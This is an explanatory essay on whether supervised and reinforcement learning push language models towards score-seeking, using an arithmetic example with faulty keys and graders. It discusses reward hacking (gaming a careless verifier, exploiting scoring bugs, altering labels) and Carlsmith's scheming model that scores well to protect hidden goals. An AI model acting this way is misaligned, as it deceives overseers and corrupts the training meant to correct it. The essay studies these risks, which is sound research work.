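# Supervised and reinforcement learning as sources of score-seeking in AI models

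## What it means for a model to seek a high score

Developers train an AI language model by computing a numerical score for what it writes or predicts, then adjusting the model so that it would score better in the same situation. A model is score-seeking if it chooses its outputs because it expects them to score well, whether or not they are true or do what somebody wanted. In supervised learning, the score measures how closely the model matches a recorded answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer and a grader, often a program, scores it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce score-seeking models.

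If the answer key for the training question "What is 7 × 8?" mistakenly lists 54, a model that aims at correct answers still gives 56. A label-matching model, which aims at the answer recorded in the training data whether or not it is true, gives 54. A score-seeking model gives whatever answer makes the recorded score high. The question and the key alone don't determine that answer, because it depends on how the marking works.

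| Situation | Aims at correct answers | Label-matching | Score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key lists 56; a program compares answers with the key | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Key lists 54; a program compares answers with the key | 56 | 54 | 54 |
| Key lists 54; a person ignores the key and works out the sum | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Key lists 56; a faulty program reverses the digits and accepts only 65 | 56 | 56 | 65 |

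The table assumes that each model has information about the answer key and how answers are marked. Without evidence of a mistake in the key, a label-matching model and a score-seeking model both write 56. Their answers can differ only if a model has, say, encountered the same mistake in earlier examples or found the marking program in a folder it can open.

Ordinary training mostly looks like the first row. If all three models do a thousand sums with a correct key and a reliable checker, each scores 1,000, so training, which relies on the scores, can't distinguish them. If the key contains ten predictable errors, the model that aims at correct answers scores 990 and appears to be the worst of the three. The other two still score 1,000, because the checker follows the key even where it is wrong. Only a disagreement between the checker's marking and the key would separate these two, and a developer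 who noticed one would presumably fix it.

Goals other than seeking a high score can produce the same scores in training. In an example from Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might feign good behaviour in training, a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins and learns to collect gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things around. The difference shows only when the model encounters other gold things, such as gold cupcakes. The motive therefore matters even while the behaviour is fine. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the model is in use.

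Words like "aim" and "motive" are shorthand here for what a model's answers depend on. Calling a model label-matching means that its answer would change if its information about the answer key changed. This leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human wanting. A real model may well have several of these dependences at once.

### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities.

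*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual order of the training stages. Pretraining comes first, and in it the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The actual next token is the label, and the loss is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the label a higher probability. If a web page contains the line "7 × 8 = 54", then 54 is the label at that spot, and a model that gives it a higher probability gets a lower loss. Supervised finetuning comes next and uses the same kind of loss on different text. Developers collect instructions with responses they approve of, and the model learns to give those responses a high probability.

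Some developers now add a training stage, called "mid-training", before finetuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as preparation for reinforcement learning, typically using 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected text, weighted towards mathematics, science and code.

In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model samples its own responses instead of taking them from a dataset, as *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes. Training raises the expected reward of these responses. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. One common grader is a reward model, a second model that developers train on human preferences and that gives the language model a numerical reward for each answer, as described in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). Another is a verifier, a program that checks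 the outcome. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Mellum 2 model chose verifiers because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they could do without a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

An unambiguous check can still be wrong. In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), the model gets a reward of 1 if a program finds that its final answer matches the recorded "ground-truth" answer, and 0 otherwise. If the recorded answer is 54, the model gets the reward for answering 54, even if that is incorrect.

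The same error can therefore reach a model in two ways. When 54 is a label, the model learns to predict it as text. The model never reads the 54 stored in a verifier, but it receives 0 for an attempt that answers 56 and 1 for an attempt that answers 54, so training makes the rewarded attempt more likely.

That second route works only if the model writes 54 at some point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports a larger-scale case in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models, which had not picked up habits of self-correction beforehand. Likewise, reasoning about graders should have to appear in some of the model's attempts before reinforcement learning can strengthen it, and it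 would come from the earlier stages of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as bringing out and refining one of them, the assistant. The characters learned in pretraining presumably include people who study to the test.

### Two definitions

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that pursue reward. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In Turner's example, a reward optimizer would take the reward and skip the pizza. If the arithmetic model were a reward optimizer, it would choose full marks for a blank page over a correct answer that nobody marks. Because the definition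 concerns only choices, an agent can meet it without having any inner representation of reward.

The other definition concerns the causes of the behaviour. It comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers treat reward-seeking, which is score-seeking where the score is a reward or a grader's verdict, as a matter of degree. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns reward. They count as graders the reward models used in training, the graders used in later evaluations and the monitors that watch a model in use, and they acknowledge that this is broader than earlier usage. Because a model might think about graders when it writes code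 but never in ordinary chat, they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

In a well-known example, an agent steering a boat in the video game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. The definitions differ on whether this counts as score-seeking. Højmark and colleagues exclude it because such an agent has no awareness of its situation and need not represent a grader. The agent at first seems to meet Turner's test for a reward optimizer, since it takes the points and abandons the race. But the test requires an agent to choose reward reliably. If the designers stopped awarding points for targets and the boat kept circling from habit, it would fail the test because it would be pursuing neither the reward nor the task.

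The 2026 definition from Højmark and colleagues and Turner's definition also treat mistakes differently. If a model answers 54 because it wrongly believes its grader wants 54, it is reward-seeking under the 2026 definition, since the belief drove the answer. Under Turner's, a model that often makes such errors is not a reward optimizer, because it does not get much reward. Højmark and colleagues also count a programming model as reward-seeking to some degree if it switches to double quotation marks because it thinks the grader likes them, even though the model gives up nothing in the task and so does not face the kind of choice Turner describes.

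The belief-based definition is more useful to an experimenter because it suggests changing what the model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour follows. The 7 × 8 case needs some care, though. If the experimenter teaches one copy of the model that the key lists 54 and another copy that it lists 56, a label-matching model will change its answer just as a score-seeking one does. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the belief about the grader and leave the belief about the key alone. Højmark and colleagues set what the grader rewards against what users and developers want, which separates reward-seeking from doing what people want, but they do not include label-matching among their alternatives.

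Neither definition specifies which number is the score. A program may report that the tests passed, write a reward into a log, and pass a reward to the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Carlsmith groups such quantities together because they agree so closely during training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on motives close to reward-seeking, distinguishes them. A model that pursued the reward used to adjust the weights would overwrite that reward if a bug allowed it, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low reward. The essay also describes related motives, such as wanting to be the model the company deploys, whatever the reward, and argues that these are about as plausible as reward-seeking, for the same reasons. If that is right, "score-seeking" covers several motives, and evidence for one is weaker evidence for the others.

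### Ends and means

A model might pursue the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Carlsmith calls the first terminal and the second instrumental, and illustrates them with engineers who make widgets. One engineer likes getting good performance reviews. Another wants good reviews to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. Both differ from a colleague who just tries to make good widgets and gets good reviews as a result.

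Carlsmith worries about the version in which a model has a long-term goal of its own. The model reasons that a low score would lead training to alter that goal, so it scores well now to keep the goal and pursue it later. It writes 54 next to 7 × 8, just as a model that simply likes high scores does. The two look the same while they are being graded, and the definition of Højmark and colleagues deliberately covers both. Reading the model's written reasoning may not help much to distinguish them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models that reason about how they are graded or overseen, and they warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, that such reasoning may be hard to classify as definitely terminal.

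Redwood Research proposes what it calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer the model control over its own weights and training process inside a sealed container. A model that cares only about reward in the present episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then decline to deploy it. A model that wants the score as a means to later influence has a reason to hold back. Redwood Research concedes that the test depends on the model's trust, because a model that suspects a trap may behave well whatever its motive.

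### Situational awareness

A model can deliberately pursue a score only if it knows that there is one. Situational awareness is the usual term for a model's knowledge that it is an AI system which people train, test and deploy, and of how that works. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) divides it into three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers build models like it, it can recognise which stage of that process it is currently in, and this knowledge is self-locating, meaning that the model connects it to itself. The paper explains the third condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until he realises that he may be the man in the story.

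A model can know that language models are scored on matching an answer key, and recognise 7 × 8 as an item from such a key, without connecting this to the answer it is about to give. Berglund and colleagues expect the general knowledge to come from pretraining, whose text includes papers and code about language models. But pretraining only trains a model to predict documents. Later stages reward accurate statements about the model itself, though Berglund and colleagues were unsure how much new knowledge a model acquires in those stages. In 2023 they judged that models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best before any finetuning. In March 2026 Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable.

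Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, stress that situational awareness comes in degrees, that behavioural tests can detect it, and that it is not awareness in the philosopher's or psychologist's sense. It can also be patchy. Carlsmith allows that a model could value something like reward while badly misunderstanding its circumstances, and gives the example, which he admits is silly, of a model that thinks it is a giraffe.

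### Labels, rewards and the choice among motives

Training selects among motives only indirectly. It adjusts the weights towards outputs that score better, which tends to preserve whatever in the model produced them. The kind of training may affect whether this favours a motive to be right, to match the answer key, or to score well.

Supervised and reinforcement learning might not differ in principle as sources of score-seeking. Carlsmith assumes reinforcement learning for most of his report but thinks the discussion mostly applies to models that learn only by predicting the next token. Turner, who restricts his own argument to one family of reinforcement learning methods, remarks that a loss also just reshapes the model. The case for a difference starts from the fact that a label gives the model the wanted answer, while a reward leaves it to find out what the grader will reward. A model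 that can reason about graders might find out sooner.

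## What labels and rewards each do to the model

Suppose a model is asked "What is 7 × 8?" and answers 56 (answer A) with probability 0.2, 65 (answer B) with probability 0.1 and 54 (answer C) with probability 0.7. The marking program compares digits but ignores their order, so it passes both A and B. Training on the label 56 then changes the model differently from training on the program's pass-or-fail results.

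A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each option. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum, so increasing one logit makes that option more likely and the others less likely. Real answers often take several tokens, but the example treats each answer as a single option and assumes training can change its logit independently of the others. In a real model, all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update for one question also affects the answers to other questions.

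### The two updates

In supervised learning the usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. Lowering the loss means raising that logarithm. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the logarithm's slope with respect to each logit. For the label's logit, the slope is 1 minus the label's probability. For every other logit, it is minus that option's probability. With 56 as the label, the step is +0.8 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.7 for C, all multiplied by a learning rate that the developer picks. The steps always add up to zero, so training only shifts the options relative to one another.

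The marking program plays no part in this, so B gets no credit for being an answer that would pass. With a learning rate of 1, the first step still raises B's probability from 0.100 to 0.102, because C's logit drops much further than B's. The second step lowers B's probability to 0.078, and further steps push it towards zero.

In reinforcement learning the model first has to sample an answer. A policy gradient method takes the slopes for the sampled answer, as if that answer were the label, and multiplies them by the reward. If the model happens to write 56, it gets a reward of 1 and the step is +0.8, −0.1, −0.7, exactly what the label would have produced. If it writes 65, it also gets a reward of 1, and the step is −0.2, +0.9, −0.7. If it writes 54, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. Weighting each case by how often it happens gives the expected step:

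- A: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = +0.14
- B: 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = +0.07
- C: 0.2 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−0.7) = −0.21

A quicker way to calculate the expected step for an answer is to multiply its probability by the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's average reward, or p(r − mean r). *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves this formula. The average here is 0.3, so A gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the other two answers get the same values as above.

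In practice, developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward before multiplying, as in the algorithm in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024). With a baseline of 0.3, writing 54, which had no effect before, lowers C by 0.09 and raises A by 0.06 and B by 0.03. The expected step stays the same, but individual steps vary less.

| | A (56) | B (65) | C (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
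| Step from the label 56 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Expected step from the reward | +0.14 | +0.07 | −0.21 |
| Starting probability, A and B swapped | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Step from the label 56 | +0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Expected step from the reward | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.21 |

The label pushes B's logit down, while the reward pushes it up. After the swap, both answers still earn the same reward, but the reward raises the wrong answer's logit twice as fast because the model samples that answer more often. This advantage compounds as training continues. If training follows the expected step in small increments until the model passes 99% of the time, the first starting point leads to 56 in about 92.5% of answers and 65 in about 6.5%. The swapped starting point reverses those figures, so the model writes 65 more than nine times in ten despite a nearly perfect score. In real training, luck also matters,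 because a few early samples can put one answer ahead when the two start close together.

The reward raises B while the label lowers it only because the marking program wrongly accepts 65. If the program accepted only 56, the expected step from the reward would be +0.16, −0.02, −0.14, which is the label's step multiplied by one fifth. An answer key can contain the same mistake. If it lists 65, the label pushes B up by 0.9 and A down by 0.2. But a key contains only the wrong answers that somebody entered, whereas a faulty program may accept wrong answers that nobody thought of, and training rewards any of these that the model samples.

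### Finetuning as a special policy gradient

The one fifth in that comparison is the model's own probability of writing 56, and in general the factor is the model's probability of the label. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rewrite supervised finetuning as a policy gradient. The model samples an answer y with probability p(y) and gets a reward of 1/p(y) if y is exactly the label and 0 otherwise. The expected policy-gradient step is then identical to the supervised step. In the example, the model writes 56 a fifth of the time and gets a reward of 5 for it, so the expected step is 0.2 × 5 × 0.8 = +0.8, the same as the supervised step.

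The two updates therefore differ in degree. Finetuning on labels behaves like reinforcement learning with an unusually strict grader that rewards only one answer, with a larger reward the less likely the model was to give that answer. A label with a probability of 0.001 gets a reward of 1,000.

Wu and colleagues suspected that these large rewards for unlikely text make finetuned models generalise poorly. They multiplied the loss on each token by the model's probability for that token, which cancels the 1/p, and called the result Dynamic Fine-Tuning. In the three-answer example, it gives the same step as the strict marking program, +0.16, −0.02, −0.14. They trained several models with each method on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 15.9% correct to 18.0% with ordinary finetuning and to 31.6% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.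 On Olympiad Bench, one of the harder sets, ordinary finetuning lowered the same model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.1%. The advantage was much smaller for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which averaged 3.2% with ordinary finetuning and 4.7% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

Wu and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy, not motives. Their results suggest that the weight 1/p matters in practice. But without this weight, training barely raises the probability of a correct answer to which the model assigns a very low probability, which is also the usual weakness of learning from rewards.

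The equivalence is mathematical, and nobody could train a model by running the policy-gradient version. If a labelled response is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one half, it would write that exact response about once in 10^60 attempts. Supervised finetuning doesn't need the model to produce the response, because the dataset already contains it. Wu and colleagues describe the reward formulation as only a theoretical lens.

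### Who observes the score

In both next-token training and standard policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the training program computes a number after the model has produced its output and uses it to change the weights. This number is a loss in the first case and a reward in the second, and it never appears in the text the model reads. The common contrast between a predictor that never observes its loss and an agent that receives a reward therefore doesn't hold for standard policy-gradient training.

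In policy-gradient training, the model acts, a separate program rates what it did, and gradient descent changes the weights to make highly rated actions more likely. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) prefers to compare this process to breeding from the dogs that sit. People tend to imagine the reward as a biscuit that a dog eats and wants more of, but the model never receives the reward. Ringer describes an imaginary conscious model that wakes up without memories, takes some actions, falls unconscious and wakes again with a slightly altered mind.

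One reader objected that breeding is the wrong comparison, because a breeder doesn't need to know what makes a dog sit, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes to the weights would help. That seems right, but it doesn't affect whether the model observes the reward. A more serious objection in the comments on Ringer's post is that algorithms such as PPO train a second component, the critic, to predict reward, and the critic learns from the reward directly. Ringer replied that the policy still gets only its observations of the environment. Another commenter pointed out that the policy and the critic often share weights, so whatever the critic learns about reward is available to the policy too.

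This sharing could help a policy represent its expected reward, but this depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chaudhry (2026) describes in *Is it RL or Data?*, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

In one respect, next-token training gives the model more information than reinforcement learning does. After the model predicts what follows "7 × 8 =", the actual next token, 56, becomes part of the input for its next prediction, so the model could in principle work out how good its last prediction was. In reinforcement learning, a model that has just written 65 continues from its own 65, with nothing to indicate whether that was right.

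A model can predict its score without receiving it as an input, just as a student can guess what the examiner wants before knowing the mark. The prediction could be about the answer key as easily as the marking program. Ringer goes further and argues, like Turner, that a trained model's goals will be something other than reward, but this doesn't follow from the missing input alone.

### What still differs

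A label usually carries more information than a reward. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) turns the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits into a guessing game with ten possible answers. If the picture shows a 3 and the model guesses 7, a label identifies the digit as a 3, while a reward of 0 only rules out the 7 and leaves nine possibilities.

This matters most when the model rarely gives the right answer. Suppose it writes 56 once in a thousand attempts, 65 once in ten, and 54 otherwise. The label still raises A by 0.999. The expected step from the reward is about 0.0009 for A and 0.09 for B, so the faulty answer grows a hundred times as fast. On a hard enough problem, a model may therefore find a wrong answer that the grader accepts well before it finds a correct one, and the reward will reinforce the wrong answer.

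Rewards also reinforce the model's own reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives a general formula for these updates that applies a coefficient to every token of the output, so a reward based only on the final answer also reinforces the tokens before it. Chaudhry's models reason step by step and then state an integer, and the reward depends only on whether the integer is correct. If a model reaches 65 by reasoning that the marking program ignores the order of digits, a reward for the 65 makes that reasoning more likely too. If the model had multiplied correctly, the reward would have reinforced the multiplication instead.

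In ordinary finetuning, someone else usually supplies both the reasoning and the answer, and the model learns to predict that text whether or not it would have reasoned that way. It may therefore learn to write an answer such as 56 after a textbook derivation, while its own habits of reasoning get no direct reinforcement because they never appear in the training data.

A third difference is that in some reinforcement learning tasks the model works in an environment that responds to it, whereas the text in next-token training is fixed in advance. A coding agent may run a set of tests, read that seven out of ten passed, edit its program and run them again. The final grader may use other tests, but the test report and the reward normally agree closely, so training can reinforce the habit of reading the report and editing until everything passes. An agent with that habit can see a close proxy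 for its score while it can still change its answer. A model that answers a sum in one attempt has no such report to read.

### Methods in between

Developers also use methods that combine features of supervised and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* fits many of them into a single formula. Each method adjusts the probability of some outputs, and the methods differ in two ways. The first is the source of the outputs, which may be a fixed dataset, an earlier copy of the model or the current model. The second is the coefficient, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each output. Ordinary finetuning uses a fixed dataset and a coefficient of 1.

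**Finetuning on filtered samples.** The model answers each question many times, and the developer finetunes it on the answers that pass the checker, using the usual cross-entropy loss. In the example, two thirds of the kept answers would be 56 and one third 65. The average step for each answer is its share of the kept answers minus its current probability, which gives +0.47 for 56, +0.23 for 65 and −0.70 for the rest. This equals the policy-gradient step divided by 0.3, the model's pass rate. So a purely supervised loss can raise B just as a reward does, if a faulty checker selects the labels from the model's own attempts.

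The two methods diverge later. A model that fits the kept samples perfectly writes 56 two thirds of the time and 65 the other third, whereas the policy gradient keeps favouring whichever answer is ahead. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that discarding failures leaves a model without negative examples, so it tends to stay close to its training data, which limits its progress until somebody draws new samples.

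Chaudhry tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with both methods, using the same prompts and the same checker. On a curated set of 73 prompts, GRPO raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3% to 77.8%, while filtered finetuning left it at 66.9%. The filter mostly kept correct answers to easy problems. On a mixed set of 100 prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 answers it kept were for hard problems. Repeating the filtering three times with fresh samples closed about 30% of the gap between the two methods. The rest presumably comes from GRPO learning from failures and drawing new samples at each of its 300 steps. *DeepSeekMath* had also found that filtered finetuning worked better with fresh samples than with old ones, and that GRPO beat both. But its GRPO runs used a trained reward model while its filter used a rule, so that comparison changed both the training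 method and the way answers were judged.

Chaudhry's comparison covers one artificial task, one base model and three runs per method. The original model solved 98% of 100 test problems when given 64 attempts at each, slightly more than the GRPO-trained versions did. This suggests that GRPO added little beyond making occasional successes reliable. If that carries over to faulty graders, reinforcement learning would turn an occasional trick into a regular one. A control run shows how closely the policy can follow what the reward measures. When the reward required only that the model state a final answer, correct or not, the share of sampled outputs with a proper answer line rose from 77% to 99%, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%.

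**Preference optimization without a reward model.** *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. It uses no separate reward model, and the model samples nothing during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can compute the gradient exactly, without estimating it from newly scored samples.

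Suppose a rater who checks digits carelessly prefers 65 to 54. At the start of training, that pair raises B's logit, lowers C's by the same amount, and leaves A's unchanged. If a careful rater compared 56 with 65, the training step would raise A's logit and lower B's. The model therefore learns the rater's mistakes much as it would learn a grader's, but only from the pairs in the dataset. If training leads the model to a new trick that would fool the rater, the trick isn't rewarded, because no new comparisons are collected.

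The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to a mathematical identity. One can calculate an implied reward for any answer from how far training has moved its probability from that of the starting model. This works whether or not the model has any representation of a rater, so it is not evidence that the model seeks reward.

**Distillation.** A second model, the teacher, supplies the target. In the simplest version, a student model trains on the teacher's probabilities instead of a single label. If the teacher gives 56 a probability of 0.90, 65 a probability of 0.01 and 54 a probability of 0.09, the student's step is the teacher's probabilities minus its own, which is +0.70 for 56, −0.09 for 65 and −0.61 for 54.

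In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses each token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student's samples determine where training takes place, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities there. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the update as a policy gradient in which each token's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. With the same teacher, writing 56 gets a reward of log(0.90/0.2), or about +1.5, and writing 65 gets log(0.01/0.1), or about −2.3. The expected step is +0.57, −0.09, −0.48.

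This method applies a policy gradient to the model's own samples, but it moves all three answers in the same directions as the label does. The reward comes from a teacher that gives 65 a low probability, and the marking program plays no part. If the teacher had learned to write 65, the model would learn to write it too. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to giving a signal for every token, whereas outcome-only reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer.

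| Method | First step for A, B, C | What sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on the label | +0.80, −0.10, −0.70 | Answer key |
| Finetuning on filtered samples | +0.47, +0.23, −0.70 | Marking program |
| DPO, with 65 preferred to 54 | 0, +0.05, −0.05 | Rater |
| Distillation on the teacher's probabilities | +0.70, −0.09, −0.61 | Teacher |
| On-policy distillation | +0.57, −0.09, −0.48 | Teacher |
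| Policy gradient | +0.14, +0.07, −0.21 | Marking program |

The DPO row assumes an update strength of 0.1, a common setting. Developers choose the learning rate for each method separately, so the signs and proportions within a row are more informative than the sizes. B rises in the three rows where a faulty judge assesses actual answers, and two of those methods train with a supervised loss.

A developer can also put the reward into the training text. Decision Transformers train on records that include the reward as an input, and they learn to predict the actions that go with it. Ringer conceded that these models do "get" reward. For the arithmetic model, the training text might read "reward 1: 56", "reward 1: 65" and "reward 0: 54", in proportion to how often the model gave each answer. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the next token. If the developer then writes "reward 1:" and lets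 the model continue, it should answer 56 two thirds of the time and 65 one third of the time.

Prompting can have a similar effect without changing the weights. A model that reads a list of attempts in which 56 and 65 are marked as passed and 54 as failed may work out what the program accepts and answer accordingly.

Of all these methods, training with the reward in the context most directly requires the model to learn which answers earn which reward, and it uses only supervised learning. Ringer nonetheless thinks of Decision Transformers as generating text to fit a description, not as wanting reward. The example supports his view, because the same model answers 54 when the developer writes "reward 0:".

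## Whether an answer can raise its score without being right

Aiming for a high score helps a model only if another output would score higher than the one it would have given anyway. Whether such an output exists depends on how outputs are scored.

When the label is fixed at 56 before the model answers, the model can lower its loss only by giving 56 a higher probability. If copies of a question carry different labels, the model minimizes its average loss by matching their proportions. Suppose 95% of the web pages that contain the sum give 56 and 5% give 54. A model that gives 54 a probability of 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.199, and one that gives it 0.01 has an average loss of about 0.240. A model that reasoned about how to lower its loss would give 54 the same probability, 0.05, as one that accurately predicted what the pages contain.

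*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents training set-ups as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diagram for supervised learning, no arrow runs from the answer to the label, because the labels are produced independently of anything the system does. Everitt and colleagues say that automated theorem proving has the same structure. A program checks a proposed proof, and if the program is sound, only a valid proof passes.

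Other graders give the model more ways to raise its score, because the output itself triggers the process that produces the score. A program that tests code runs whatever the model submits, so if it tries only three inputs, code that merely stores the three answers will pass. Any feature that a reward model has learned to associate with good answers, such as length or a confident tone, can raise the reward on its own. A human rater may believe a persuasive wrong answer. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of reward modelling, people give feedback on the system's past behaviour and the reward model learns from that feedback, so an output can also change what earns reward later.

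A verifier that correctly compares the final answer with a recorded one accepts only that answer. The recorded answer is in effect a label, which the model has to find by trial and error. Whether an answer can raise its score without being right therefore doesn't depend only on whether the model is trained with labels or rewards.

### Two sets of a thousand questions

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions with recorded answers, and 50 of those answers are wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because the person who compiled the key always rounded down. A model that aims at correct answers will lose marks on those 50 questions, while one that aims to match the key can learn to round down and keep them.

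The developer then uses a verifier on another 1,000 questions, and this time the recorded answers are all correct. But the verifier searches the whole response for the recorded number, so a response that lists every whole number from 1 to 100 passes whenever the answer is in that range. The model can solve 700 of the questions, and 100 of the other 300 have answers between 1 and 100. It scores 700 if it answers honestly, and 800 if it seeks a higher score by listing the numbers for every question it can't solve.

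| Model | Labelled questions, 50 with predictable errors | Questions with a careless verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at correct answers | 950 | 700 |
| Label-matching | 1,000 | 700 |
| Score-seeking | 1,000 | 800 |

With labels, training favours label-matching over truth by 50 questions. It never favours score-seeking over label-matching, because the two models give identical answers. If anything, the score-seeking model is at a slight disadvantage, because it has to work out what will score well from what the key contains, and a mistake in that extra step would lower its score. The 50-question advantage also depends on the errors in the key being predictable. If they were random typing mistakes, no model could anticipate them on new questions, and all three models would match the key on about 950.

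With the verifier, the extra step earns 100 marks. The score-seeking model therefore stays ahead unless thinking about the verifier makes it miss at least 100 of the 700 questions it could otherwise solve, or one in seven.

Turning the second set into labelled questions would stop the trick from working. If the label is 37, a model that writes out the numbers from 1 to 100 has a high loss. On a question it can't solve, a model trying to lower its loss does best by spreading its probability over the likely answers, which a label-matching model does anyway.

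A model that lists numbers from habit, without any idea that a verifier exists, also scores 800. Reward favours the trick whatever produces it.

### Does supervised training rule out reward hacking?

Supervised training might rule out reward hacking if the labels can't be gamed. Dai (2019) made this claim about question-answering systems in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, subject to two conditions. During training, only an automated program may see the system's answer, and it may only measure the distance between the answer and the label. Whoever produces the label may look at the question but must not be influenced by the answer. Under these conditions, Dai wrote, "reward hacking and self-confirming predictions can't happen".

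Turner objected in the comments that the loss is computed by a physical machine, which the system's answers can affect. Some string of characters might trigger a bug in the program that reads it. He argued that making the program harder to break would still leave developers running a system that looks for ways to break it. Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that gradient descent would not optimise for such behaviour.

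Suppose a certain string would crash the scoring program and make it record a loss of zero. In ordinary next-token training, the program reads off the label's probability and the model doesn't have to write anything, so the string can't cause the crash. Training lowers its probability along with that of every other wrong answer. Even if the model did write the string and the loss became zero, the weights would not change, so the string would not become more likely. In reinforcement learning, suppose the same string makes the program record a reward of 1,000. Once the model samples it, the policy gradient raises its probability with a multiplier of 1,000.

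Christiano later argued more generally, in a comment on another essay by Turner, that the physical machinery that computes the loss matters most when the loss depends on what happens after the system acts. Under imitation learning, where the system learns to reproduce recorded behaviour, he thought this machinery had no special significance, because gradient descent won't select policies that interfere with it. He added that a policy might still interfere with the learning process in other ways. For instance, a system that seized resources could persist regardless of what the training code rewarded.

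Demski, who also works on alignment theory, distinguished supervised from reinforcement learning by how each updates the system. In supervised learning, the update uses information about what the system should have output and moves it towards a version that would have output that. He preferred the name "imitative learning" because this includes next-token prediction as well as learning from labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, the update uses only information about how well the system's own output did.

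Demski's criterion doesn't prevent a model from learning a grader's mistakes. Finetuning on filtered samples meets the criterion, but can still teach the model to write 65 if a faulty marking program picks the targets. The criterion covers how the system learns from a label, not where the label came from. Dai's requirement of an independent label covers the source.

Dai came to think his original claim was too strong. His exchange with Turner and Christiano led him to compare two systems. One minimises the actual distance between its answer and the label, and the other minimises the number the scoring program records. They behave identically in every training episode where nobody tampers with the program, so their losses are the same. Dai then noticed that even the first system might reduce the distance by changing the label, if it could. He wanted a system that would minimise the distance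 while ignoring any influence it had over the label, and he called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

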